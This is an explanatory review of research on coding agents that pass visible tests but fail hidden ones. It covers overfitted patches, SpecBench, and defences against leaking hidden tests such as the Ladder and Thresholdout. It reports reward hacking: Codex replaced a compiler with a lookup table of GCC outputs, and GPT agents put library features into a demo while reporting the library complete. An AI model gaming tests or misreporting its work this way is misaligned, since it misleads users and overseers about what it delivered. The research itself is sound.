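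The hidden test checks four values, and the new code handles three of them: a nested dictionary, a list and a plain string. It fails on the fourth, a dictionary whose key is the pair `('a', 'b')`. JSON allows only text as a key, so `json.dumps` raises an error, and the code returns the placeholder that Django uses for an empty field. The hidden test passes only if the value appears in Python's notation. With the revised patch, an administrator would see a field that contains data marked as empty.

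The model used the standard function for the job and even anticipated that the function might fail, so it doesn't appear to have cheated. But the loop tried only the value in the issue, so it never tested the last line of the patch. Ahmed and colleagues found that, across all the issues, overfitted patches tended to contain more untested lines. With Claude, the generated test's median coverage of the changed lines was 100% for correct patches and less than 80% for overfitted ones. The averages were closer, at 95% and 90%, so low coverage is at best a warning sign, though it is easy to check because it doesn't require the hidden tests.

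### Hiding the test, and revealing the real one

If a model fits its code to a test it can read, hiding the test might help. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the loop, first with the extra context and then without it, telling the model only whether its code had passed.

| What the model received | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: new passes | Of these, correct | GPT-4o: new passes | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
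| Test and extra context | 22 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Pass or fail, with extra context | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

Hiding the test led to fewer false passes but also fewer correct repairs. In every condition, more than half of the new passes were wrong. The numbers are too small to rank the conditions, but no condition made a pass clearly more trustworthy. Information about a failure seems to help the model fit the test about as much as it helps the model find the real fault. Without that information, the model can still keep changing the code until something passes, much as the students did with their pass counts.

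The loop also let the models change the test, which could have been an easy way to pass, but they seldom did so. With the test visible, Claude changed only the code in 18 of its 22 new passes, and GPT-4o did the same in 16 of its own.

The researchers then gave the loop the real acceptance tests instead of a generated test. This is a limit study, since a developer with an open issue seldom has such tests. With Claude, 13 of the 223 patches that passed the acceptance tests (5.8%) broke older tests that should have continued to pass. With GPT-4o, 22 of 194 did (11.3%).

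These rates look much better than 25.5% and 35.9%, but they count only damage to older behaviour, because the acceptance tests were now guiding the revisions and could no longer expose code that fitted them too closely. A fair comparison would need a third set of tests that no one had used. The limit study does establish that a loop can produce code that passes the project's own tests for a new behaviour and still breaks an old one. Running the older tests before accepting a patch would catch such damage, but, as Ahmed and colleagues note, the system has no advance information about which older tests ought to pass after the change.

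Both models are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. Newer models write correct patches far more often, but the models Peng and colleagues tested in 2026 still did better on the tests they could use than on the ones they couldn't.

### Telling the model to ignore the tests

Telling a model not to use the tests is easier than hiding them. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) tested whether such an instruction works. It gave five small models the 148 hard tasks of BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with about six tests each, under five conditions. The prompt included no tests, all the tests, or about half of them. In two of the conditions with tests, the prompt also told the model not to use them to write its code. The models wrote each program in one attempt, with no correction loop. The table gives the percentage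 of programs that passed the full set of tests.

| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |

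Seeing all the tests roughly doubled the models' pass rate, and telling them not to use the tests barely changed that rate. The ban did change how some models wrote code. When Ministral-8B saw all the tests, its programs differed by about 41 lines on average from those it wrote without tests. With the ban, the difference fell to 18 lines, but the programs passed just as often.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models routinely override such a prohibition. The pass rates show that the tests influenced the code, but not that a model knowingly broke the rule. Once a model has read a test that clears up an ambiguous request, the test will affect its answer even if the model is trying to comply. The distinction matters little to someone designing a loop, because a pass on tests that were in the prompt is not independent evidence, even if the instructions forbid using them.

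When all the tests were visible, the same tests also produced the score, so the jump from 24% to 55% mixes better code with code that merely fits the tests. The conditions with half the tests visible are more informative because a program also had to pass the hidden half. All five models still did much better than with no tests, so the benefit of the visible tests carried over to the hidden ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say they did not observe overfitting to weak tests. BigCodeBench's tests are unusually thorough, covering about 99% of the branches in the reference solutions, and the result might be different with less thorough tests.

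The researchers also read the programs for more than 30 tasks on which the conditions differed strongly. Most often, the models had treated the tests as a more exact version of the request. One task asks for a program that extracts data from "a given URL or local file". All the models assumed that a local file would be given as an ordinary path, such as `/home/user/data`, until they were shown the tests, which used addresses beginning with `file://`. They then wrote programs that handled only those addresses. These programs pass the tests but give an error if a user types an ordinary path, which is wrong only if the request, rather than the tests, defines the task.

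In another task, the program must raise an error if a dictionary called "Countries" is missing from its input. OpenCoder-8B wrote a correct program when given half the tests, but when given all of them, it wrote code that substitutes an empty dictionary for a missing one and so never raises the error. The model apparently copied this from one of the additional tests, which contains an empty dictionary.

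Some changes didn't affect correctness. Phi-4 solved one task under every condition, but it divided the program into four smaller functions without tests and wrote a single block with at most one helper when it had them. Functional tests wouldn't detect this difference, but someone changing the code later might notice it.

### When the loop gets nothing to correct

A wrong program can also pass every visible test on the first attempt, even when no failed test or test in the prompt has shaped it. If the model in the prime-number example had started with the rule "2 and every odd number", all four visible tests would have passed and the loop would have ended without an error message. Since the loop would have ended before any repair, more rounds, clearer feedback or a model better at repair would not have helped.

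This silent case accounts for most of the false passes in the experiment on real issues. Of Claude's 64 overfitted patches, 50 had passed the generated test before any revision, as had 58 of GPT-4o's 71. The loop then made the overfitting worse.

Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, counted silent cases, in which a solution passes every public test but fails the full tests. Three open models (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B) each wrote one solution per problem for HumanEval and MBPP, both with their extended tests, and for recent problems from LiveCodeBench, which draws on programming competitions. Of the 488 solutions that failed the full tests, 212 (43%) were silent cases.

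With *a* at 43%, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by only 2.3, compared with ten in the previous section's invented example. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a passing solution would be correct about half the time. The 43% is an average over problems with very different tests, and the public tests of HumanEval and MBPP are known to be thin, so it is a poor guide to a project with a thorough test suite.

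Jha's main question was whether failed tests can show a model where to make a repair. A standard method gives each line of the program a suspicion score:

score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *g*))

Here *F* is the number of failing tests, *f* is the number of failing tests that run the line, and *g* is the number of passing tests that run it. If two tests fail and both run a line that no passing test runs, the line scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. If six passing tests also run it, the score falls to 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5. In a silent case, *F* is zero, so the score cannot be calculated.

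With the public tests, the method could pick out a usable part of the program in only 44 of the 488 solutions, or 9%. Jha takes this as the share of failures that a loop could act on if it waits for a failing test. That is true of a loop that needs to locate the fault, but a simpler loop that only passes on the error message could have attempted a repair on many of the other solutions that failed a public test. When Jha added up to 80 of the extended tests per problem, the silent cases almost disappeared and the number of solutions with a usable part rose to 177, so the public tests had limited the result more than the method had. But 177 is an upper bound, because the added tests also counted toward the final score and no real loop would have had them.

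Jha compared three ways to use 16 further attempts on these solutions. The model could rewrite only the most suspicious lines, rewrite an equally long stretch chosen at random, or write a completely new solution without seeing the failed one. The random stretch was a control for whether the location of the edit mattered. Writing new solutions worked best, with at least one of the 16 fully correct for 27.8% of the failed programs, compared with 6.8% for rewriting the suspicious lines and about 1% for rewriting random ones. In almost half of the attempts on the suspicious lines, the model reproduced the original lines exactly.

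Starting afresh had a clear advantage for both Qwen models and for a fourth model, Mistral-Small-24B, but not for Gemma. The study is a workshop paper by a single researcher, and its repair method is narrower than an ordinary correction loop because the model was given the code around the gap but no error message. Its results are therefore compatible with Arimbur's finding that repair with error messages slightly outperformed independent attempts for Llama 3.3 70B. With only the 44 solutions that the public tests could locate, the comparison was inconclusive. Starting afresh also doesn't solve the silent case by itself, because a loop makes no new attempt when all its tests pass.

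One way around this is to keep revising regardless of what the tests show. Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, compared two systems. CodeSIM runs its program on the public examples that come with a problem and accepts the program if they pass. If one fails, the model works through that example step by step to find the fault. Silva and Perera's own system, DryRUN, gets no examples and never runs the code. The model writes a plan and improves it twice. Then it writes the program, invents an input, traces what the program would do with it, and revises the plan and the code. It does this twice, regardless of what it finds, and then polishes the result.

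Silva and Perera tested DryRUN and CodeSIM on 80 LiveCodeBench problems from after March 2025, with three runs each. With GPT-5 mini, DryRUN solved 67.5% and CodeSIM 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, DryRUN solved 69.6% and CodeSIM 74.6%. They regard both differences as within the variation between runs, so DryRUN did about as well as CodeSIM even though, unlike CodeSIM, it had no examples and could not run its code.

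Silva and Perera define the "overconfidence gap" as the problems where a program passes the public examples but fails the hidden tests. On the 37 hard problems, CodeSIM had a larger gap than DryRUN with both models, which they attribute to CodeSIM's reliance on examples that are too easy.

However, a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse code. Suppose that two systems each solve 20 of the 37 problems, and that 10 of the 17 wrong programs pass the public examples in the first system and 5 in the second. The first system has twice the gap but solves just as many problems. A loop that revises until the examples pass tends to widen the gap, because some of the programs it revises become correct and others pass the examples while still being wrong. With Gemini 3 Flash, CodeSIM had the larger gap on the hard problems and still solved more of them, 57.7% against 49.6%. The gap does affect how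 reliably passing the examples indicates a correct program. In the hypothetical case, 20 of the 30 programs that pass are correct in the first system, compared with 20 of 25 in the second.

It is also doubtful that the invented inputs made DryRUN competitive. The researchers added its steps one at a time for GPT-5 mini on the hard problems. Writing the program directly solved 27.9%, and planning with two rounds of improvement raised this to 48.6%. Two rounds of tracing brought it to 49.5%, a difference well within the noise, and the final polish brought it to 53.2%. Silva and Perera suggest also running the program on the invented inputs and comparing the real output with the model's traced output. The loop could then use a mismatch as feedback even when every public example passes, but the mistake could be in the trace as easily as in the code.

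## Large programs that pass every visible test

The programs in the previous section were single functions or small repairs. Coding agents now also write whole databases and compilers. Someone who asks for fifty thousand lines of code is unlikely to read them, so the test results may be the only evidence that the program works.

### Why the gap can grow with size

Developers often write a few tests for each feature, so the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The number of ways features can interact grows much faster. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features and 120 groups of three, while one with 40 has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most of these combinations cause no trouble, but users will eventually try some that no test covers.

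Suppose each feature of a program works on its own, so the program passes every single-feature test, but any two features work together only 95% of the time, independently of the other pairs. A task that uses five features at once depends on ten pairs, so it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The pass rate on such tasks would be about 40 percentage points lower than on the single-feature tests, even though the program contains no code meant to game the tests.

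*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this difference. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines, as measured in the reference programs. The agent receives a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. In the SQL database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification warns that features will be used together, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

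The researchers tested three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. A search program prompted each agent repeatedly and chose which version of the code to develop further. In about 2,000 runs, the agents usually ended up passing nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely.

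According to the abstract, the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The figure therefore describes bad runs rather than typical ones, though the average gap also grew. At that rate, doubling program size adds about 8 points to the 90th percentile. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

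Size is only a rough guide to the gap on a particular task, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The larger tasks also have thinner tests, as the table's last column shows.

| Size of the reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Average hidden tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 10.4 |
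| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 1.2 |

The benchmark therefore can't show whether the gap would grow if the visible tests grew along with the code. Programming language may also affect the gap, because most of the short tasks use Python and all of the long ones use C or Go. Still, Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. As a program grows, its parts share more data and assumptions, and an agent can pass tests of single features without handling any of these correctly.

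### Stronger models, longer searches and richer tests

Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and found that hidden scores rose with ability while visible scores stayed almost the same. A user who switched to a cheaper model would see little change in the visible results even if the program became much worse. But even strong models were far from reliable. Claude Code, for example, had a gap of 43 to 48 points with every search method.

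The researchers compared three search methods. Linear keeps revising the latest version. Autoresearch also works in a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of versions, picks the most promising one, and drafts, debugs or improves from there. No method was best for every agent. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. All four researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and three co-wrote the paper that introduced it. They have an interest in this comparison, although the results don't clearly favour AIDE.

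Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues tracked the average gap across the middle half of runs at each step, and it never settled at zero. For Codex and Claude Code, it rose later in the search, and the gap in the worst runs often widened. An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, found a similar pattern when models tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The share of tasks that showed a speed-up on the visible measure but none in a full training run rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

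As a remedy, the researchers added combinations to the visible tests at two levels of difficulty and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. They attribute the increase to the agent struggling to satisfy more tests that made conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed.

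These changes are hard to interpret because the added tests alter the visible score as well as the program. Suppose a program passes all the visible tests, which each cover one feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combine features. The gap is 65 points. If half the visible tests are replaced with combinations of similar difficulty, the same program's visible score drops to 67.5% and its gap to 32.5 points. Comparing hidden scores would avoid this problem. The SQL task also has only 11 hidden tests, so each counts for about 9 points, and the large improvement there amounts to roughly three tests per run.

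### A lookup table and a set of separate parts

Zhao and colleagues describe two programs whose large gaps have very different causes. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex used GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, to find the outputs of the C programs in the visible tests, and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The finished "compiler" computes a hash, a short code derived from the input program's text, looks it up in the table, and emits instructions that print the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

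Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex also wrote the lookup table, but AIDE's search procedure chose it over the compiler, which would have been far more useful, because the table had the higher visible score. Any procedure that keeps the version with the best visible score would have made the same choice.

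The other program was a SQL database that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It had separate pieces of code for selecting, joining, grouping and filtering, and each worked alone. The following query, written here as an illustration, needs them to work together. It lists the departments with more than five employees:

```sql
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees e JOIN departments d ON e.dept_id = d.id
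GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The join creates a table with columns from both sources. The grouping code then has to find the department name in that table, and the filter has to use each group's count. In the agent's program, the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join, because the parts of the program had no shared record of which columns existed. Each part was reasonable given its own tests. Adding this query to the visible tests would expose the fault, but fixing it properly might require redesigning the program around such a record.

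### Claude's C Compiler

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that an earlier project had built without SpecBench. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents wrote it over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions at a cost of about $20,000. The main check was GCC's torture suite, more than 900 C programs for testing compilers. InfoQ (2026) reports that the compiler passed 99% of the suite, while Zhao and colleagues say it passed all of it.

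On SpecBench, Claude's compiler passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points. In nearly all of the roughly 50 hidden-test failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice or passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The hidden tests include 61 such invalid programs. The compiler handled more than 97% of the valid combinations correctly.

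The torture suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so it gave the agents no reason to work on rejecting invalid ones. According to InfoQ, each agent also compiled a random part of the Linux kernel with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, which kept the agents from all chasing the same bug. The kernel's source code is valid too, so this check didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid programs either.

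The hidden score probably overstates how well the compiler works, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite, which the agents had used throughout their work. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the others.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that careful human guidance doesn't prevent such gaps. They describe a 186,000-line compiler built under continuous human supervision, but Carlini, who ran the project, describes 100,000 lines written "without active human intervention". The sizes may refer to different versions, but the accounts of supervision conflict, so the case is weak evidence of what a closely involved developer would have caught.

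### Whether the gap is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap as reward hacking and a gap of zero as none. The lookup table is clearly reward hacking, but much of their evidence is not. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, while missed edge cases and failures to combine features were much more common. They say that the agent that wrote the SQL database was not deliberately hacking, and they suggest that some combinations of features are hard to build.

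Claude's C Compiler is an even clearer counterexample, because the agents never used SpecBench's visible tests and so couldn't have fitted the program to them. Its gap appeared because the hidden tests cover something the visible ones leave out. A gap of zero doesn't show that a program is useful or that it wasn't written to game the tests, since some of the AIDE runs had a gap of zero because their compilers didn't work at all. The gap is best read as a measure of how much the visible results overstate the program's quality, whatever the cause.

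In SpecBench, the agents always had visible tests to run. Measuring how much the tests contribute to the gap between single features and combinations would require a comparison with agents that work from the specification alone. Those agents' programs might also do worse on combinations, and only the extra gap in programs written with visible tests would come from working against the tests.

### A working demo and an unused library

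*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) included a condition without tests. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, asked agents to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's set of interface components, as a reusable library for the web framework Angular. The original uses React, another web framework. The agents could read and run the original, so they had an exact reference for how the table should behave.

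The 222 tests operate a web page in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking whether the rows change order. A library has no page of its own, so the tests need a demo application that displays the table. An agent with access to the tests could run them any number of times, but it saw only their names and whether each passed.

The researchers tested GitHub Copilot's command-line agent under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it had access and was told to use the tests as a development aid, not as the goal. In the third, it had access under looser instructions without that warning. They ran each condition three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5, for a total of 18 runs.

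They then checked whether the demo actually used the library. For four functions (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation), they looked for the code that implemented each one. If the demo contained its own version of a function, someone who installed the library would get either code that the tests had never run or no such function. The table lists the three runs in each condition in order.

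| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents without access to the tests delivered real but incomplete libraries. When agents had access, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 tests, but in 7 of those 11 the demo did some of the work that belonged in the library. In the remaining run, GPT never ran the tests, scored 161, and produced a real library much like those from agents without access.

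To confirm these findings, Ma and colleagues replaced functions in the library with versions that do nothing, a technique called no-op ablation, and ran the tests again. In one Claude run whose demo used the library, disabling the library's resizing code reduced the number of passing resize tests from 29 to 17. In a GPT run with the same perfect score, all 29 still passed because the demo had its own resizing code. The ablation had no effect in any of the 12 cases where the library contained a function that the demo ignored. In 8 other cases, the library had no working version of the function to disable.

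In the most extreme GPT run, the model delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its final message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the completed work. In another run, GPT wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". That is fairly strong evidence that it was building for the tests, although it doesn't establish that the model knew it was failing to deliver what the user had asked for.

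Access to the tests also improved some of the libraries. In four of Claude's six runs with access, all four functions ran through the library and every test passed, whereas its libraries without access had 33 to 57 failures. But in these four runs, Claude left out other things that the tests didn't check. Without access, it always included the file needed to publish an Angular library and wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests, but it did neither in any run with access. Some of this difference may reflect its choice of different build tools.

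Ma and colleagues say that the agents were not reward hacking, because the tests were sound, their source code was hidden, and a correct library would have passed them all. Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for an accidental failure to combine features. If the term means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure, it seems to fit the demo that passes in place of the library better than the SQL database whose parts were not combined.

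The test design allowed this because the score didn't depend on whether the demo used the library. A stricter verifier could supply its own demo and load the agent's library into it. The researchers did something similar to score the agents that had no access, which hadn't supplied demos. Most of the libraries needed a hand-written adapter because each agent had organised its code differently. This method can also inflate a score. One of the researchers' demos at first supplied behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting the demo reduced the score from 170 to 148.

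The study covers one task, two models and three runs per condition, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. The conditions also differ in more than feedback, because agents with access to the tests needed a demo to run them, which gave those agents a second product to build and a place to put the missing functions. The two sets of instructions differ in several ways, so Claude's lapses under the looser set can't be attributed to the missing warning alone. The warning did not prevent lapses by GPT in either of the runs where it used the tests.

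### Requirements that functional tests do not touch

A program can combine its features correctly and still be unsafe or too poorly written to maintain. An early example was GenProg's patch for libtiff, which passed the tests but brought back a security hole. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026) looked for such cases in the output of seven agent systems, all running the small model GPT-4o mini. They gave each system 150 Python tasks, some from a set of insecure code examples and some from real vulnerabilities that developers had fixed.

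This produced 1,030 usable results. The researchers examined those that passed the available functional checks with a security scanner and a scoring rule that detects risky patterns, such as user input reaching a system command. These methods flagged 252 results. After reading the code, they confirmed 170 as insecure and dismissed the other 82 as false alarms.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, often by keeping the dangerous call already in the code. In one task, a program built a system command from outside input, which could let an attacker add their own commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the input but left the command as it was. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the repair passed.

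In another 52 cases, the agent introduced a new weakness. In the remaining 36, it added a defence that an attacker could get around. One repair was meant to keep users inside a permitted folder but compared file paths as plain text. A check of that kind that permits every path beginning with `/srv/files` would also allow access to `/srv/files-private`.

Bai and colleagues argue that better test coverage alone is unlikely to remove such failures. That seems right for a password written into the source code, because it doesn't change what the program does. But a test that supplied a malicious input would catch the unsafe command, and one that requested a file from the neighbouring folder would catch the faulty path check. Nobody had written those tests. Most of the multi-agent systems also had a model as reviewer, but in the confirmed cases it rarely noticed the problem.

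The 170 cases, about 17% of the results, show that a repair can pass its tests without providing the security fix the user asked for. The 17% is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose some of the tasks to find more examples of particular failures, the scanner can miss weaknesses, and the model is small and old. Many of the failures also appeared in several systems on the same task, so the 170 cases are not independent.

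Code review covers a wider set of requirements. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to judge pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project, as they normally would. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the results. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that people had checked for faulty tests.

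The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would receive an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

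Only some of these rejected patches are false passes in the sense used so far. The maintainers rejected some because the patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as needless length or not following the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected most of the additional passing patches for quality alone.

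The review was somewhat artificial. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The models had only one chance to submit a patch, whereas a human contributor would normally receive comments and revise. METR thinks it likely that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. A maintainer's comments could also serve as feedback in a correction loop, covering requirements the tests leave out, but each round would take the maintainer's time.

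## How repeated scoring reveals hidden tests

Hidden tests are a good check on finished code because the model has never used them. But if a loop runs the code against them, returns the result and lets the model try again, each result gives the model some information about the tests. After enough submissions, it can fit its code to a suite it has never read. The students in Smith and colleagues' study seem to have done this using only a count of passed tests.

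### One hundred answers

Suppose a task asks for 100 yes-or-no answers in a fixed order, and a grader has the correct ones. If the grader marks each answer separately, a model can learn all the correct answers from one submission by answering yes to every question. The correct answer is no wherever the grader marks yes wrong.

If the grader returns only the number of correct answers, a model can find all the answers to a test of 100 yes/no questions in about 100 submissions. It starts by answering yes to everything and scores, say, 52. Then it changes the first answer to no. If the score rises to 53, the model keeps the change, and if it falls to 51, the model changes the answer back. It repeats this for each remaining answer. A model with no knowledge of the subject can get a perfect score this way, but it would do no better than chance on 100 new questions.

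If the grader reports only whether all 100 answers are correct, each failure rules out just one of about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, so guessing would practically never succeed.

### What a coding agent learns from each kind of result

A hidden software test is harder to work out than the answer to a yes-or-no question, because the agent knows neither the test's input nor its expected output. How much the agent learns depends on the message it gets back.

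| Result returned | What one submission reveals | What the agent learns by comparing submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full failure log | The input, expected value and actual value of each failed test | Whether a change fixed each of these cases |
| List of failed tests | Which tests failed, and often the feature each one checks, from its name | Which tests a change fixed or broke |
| Number of tests passed | How far the code is from passing | Whether a change fixed more tests than it broke |
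| Pass or fail for the whole suite | Whether the code passes | Nothing more until a version passes |

With a full log, the agent can copy the expected values into its code, so the tests are hidden only until they first fail. A total reveals much less, but it can still lead the agent to make the code worse. In the prime-number example, the hidden inputs were 1, 9, 11, 25 and 97, and the rule "2 and every odd number" passed two of the five tests. Suppose the agent changes the rule to return False for every number from 12 to 50. The total rises to three because 25 is now classified correctly, and the visible tests still pass. But the change corrects nine numbers and breaks ten primes, so the function is slightly worse. A loop that keeps any change that raises the total would keep this one.

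Withholding detail also makes it harder for a model to improve its work. *MoMHa* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around a language model, compared kinds of feedback on one synthetic text-classification task. The best accuracy was 57.0% when the search received full records of each run and 41.0% when it received only scores. The search systems GEPA and Autoresearch still return only an average score from their held-out examples, to avoid overfitting, according to *RoboPhD* (2026). Withholding detail doesn't make a pass trustworthy either. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the new passes were wrong when the model learned only whether its code had passed.

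### Guesses made in advance and guesses that use the scores

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem with held-out data, the examples they set aside to measure how well a trained model does on new cases. If they choose among many models by their scores on the same examples, the winner's score is too high. The size of the error depends on whether they used earlier scores to design later models.

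Suppose first that someone prepares *k* submissions before seeing any score, and the grader scores them all on *n* items drawn at random from a large population. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within this distance of the submission's true accuracy on the whole population:

√(ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*))

With 100 items and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 14 percentage points for one submission, 20 for a hundred and 25 for ten thousand. For *k* submissions and *n* items, the margin grows only like √((log *k*)/*n*), so additional submissions add little error.

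Using the scores to choose later submissions can do far more harm. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that starts with random submissions, keeps those that got at least half the answers right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. These agree with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their small advantages. In the 100-answer example, the best of 100 random submissions would get about 62 answers right, while the vote would get about 70. With 10,000 random submissions, the best would get about 69 and the vote practically all of them. The vote's true accuracy on new questions is still 50%. The gap between its score and its true accuracy grows like √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test answers, until it approaches its maximum.

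Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard scored submissions against 4,000 of 12,000 hidden answers and returned scores to five decimal places. The final submission scored well above chance on the 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

### The Ladder

One way to limit the leak is to report only whether a submission beats the best one so far. That isn't enough by itself. In the 100-answer example, the model could still change one answer at a time and keep each change that the grader called an improvement. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, also requires each improvement to exceed a fixed step, η:

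1. Measure the new submission's error on the held-out items.
2. If the error is lower than the best reported error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a step of 5 percentage points, changing one answer in 100 never produces a new score. The model would have to gain between four and eight answers at once, because the Ladder compares each error with the rounded one it last reported. With 52 right answers, for example, the reported error is 50%, so the model would need at least 56 to get a new score. The reported score can also improve only about 20 times, because an error can't fall below zero, and this limits how closely later submissions can depend on the hidden answers.

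Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the reported error very likely differs from the lowest true error among the submissions so far by at most a constant times ((log *kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). This holds however the participant chooses the submissions. The drawback is that the participant gets no score for a submission that fails to beat the best. No method can bring this gap below the order of √((log *k*)/*n*), even for submissions prepared in advance.

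They also give a version that sets the step automatically from how much the two submissions' results differ across items. In the simulated attack, its scores stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, though, so the Ladder had little to correct.

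### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each result on the held-out set with the result on the training set, which the analyst can use freely. It has a threshold *T* and a budget *B*:

1. Compute the average result on the training set and on the held-out set.
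2. If the two differ by no more than *T*, with some random noise added to the threshold, return the training result.
3. If they differ by more, return the held-out result with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

In software, the visible tests would take the place of the training set, and the algorithm would reveal detail about the hidden tests only when the two pass rates were far apart. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and the noise is too small to matter. If a program passes 97% of the visible tests and 95% of the hidden ones, the agent receives 97% and learns only that the two rates are close. If the program passes 97% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the agent receives roughly 60% and uses up one unit of the budget.

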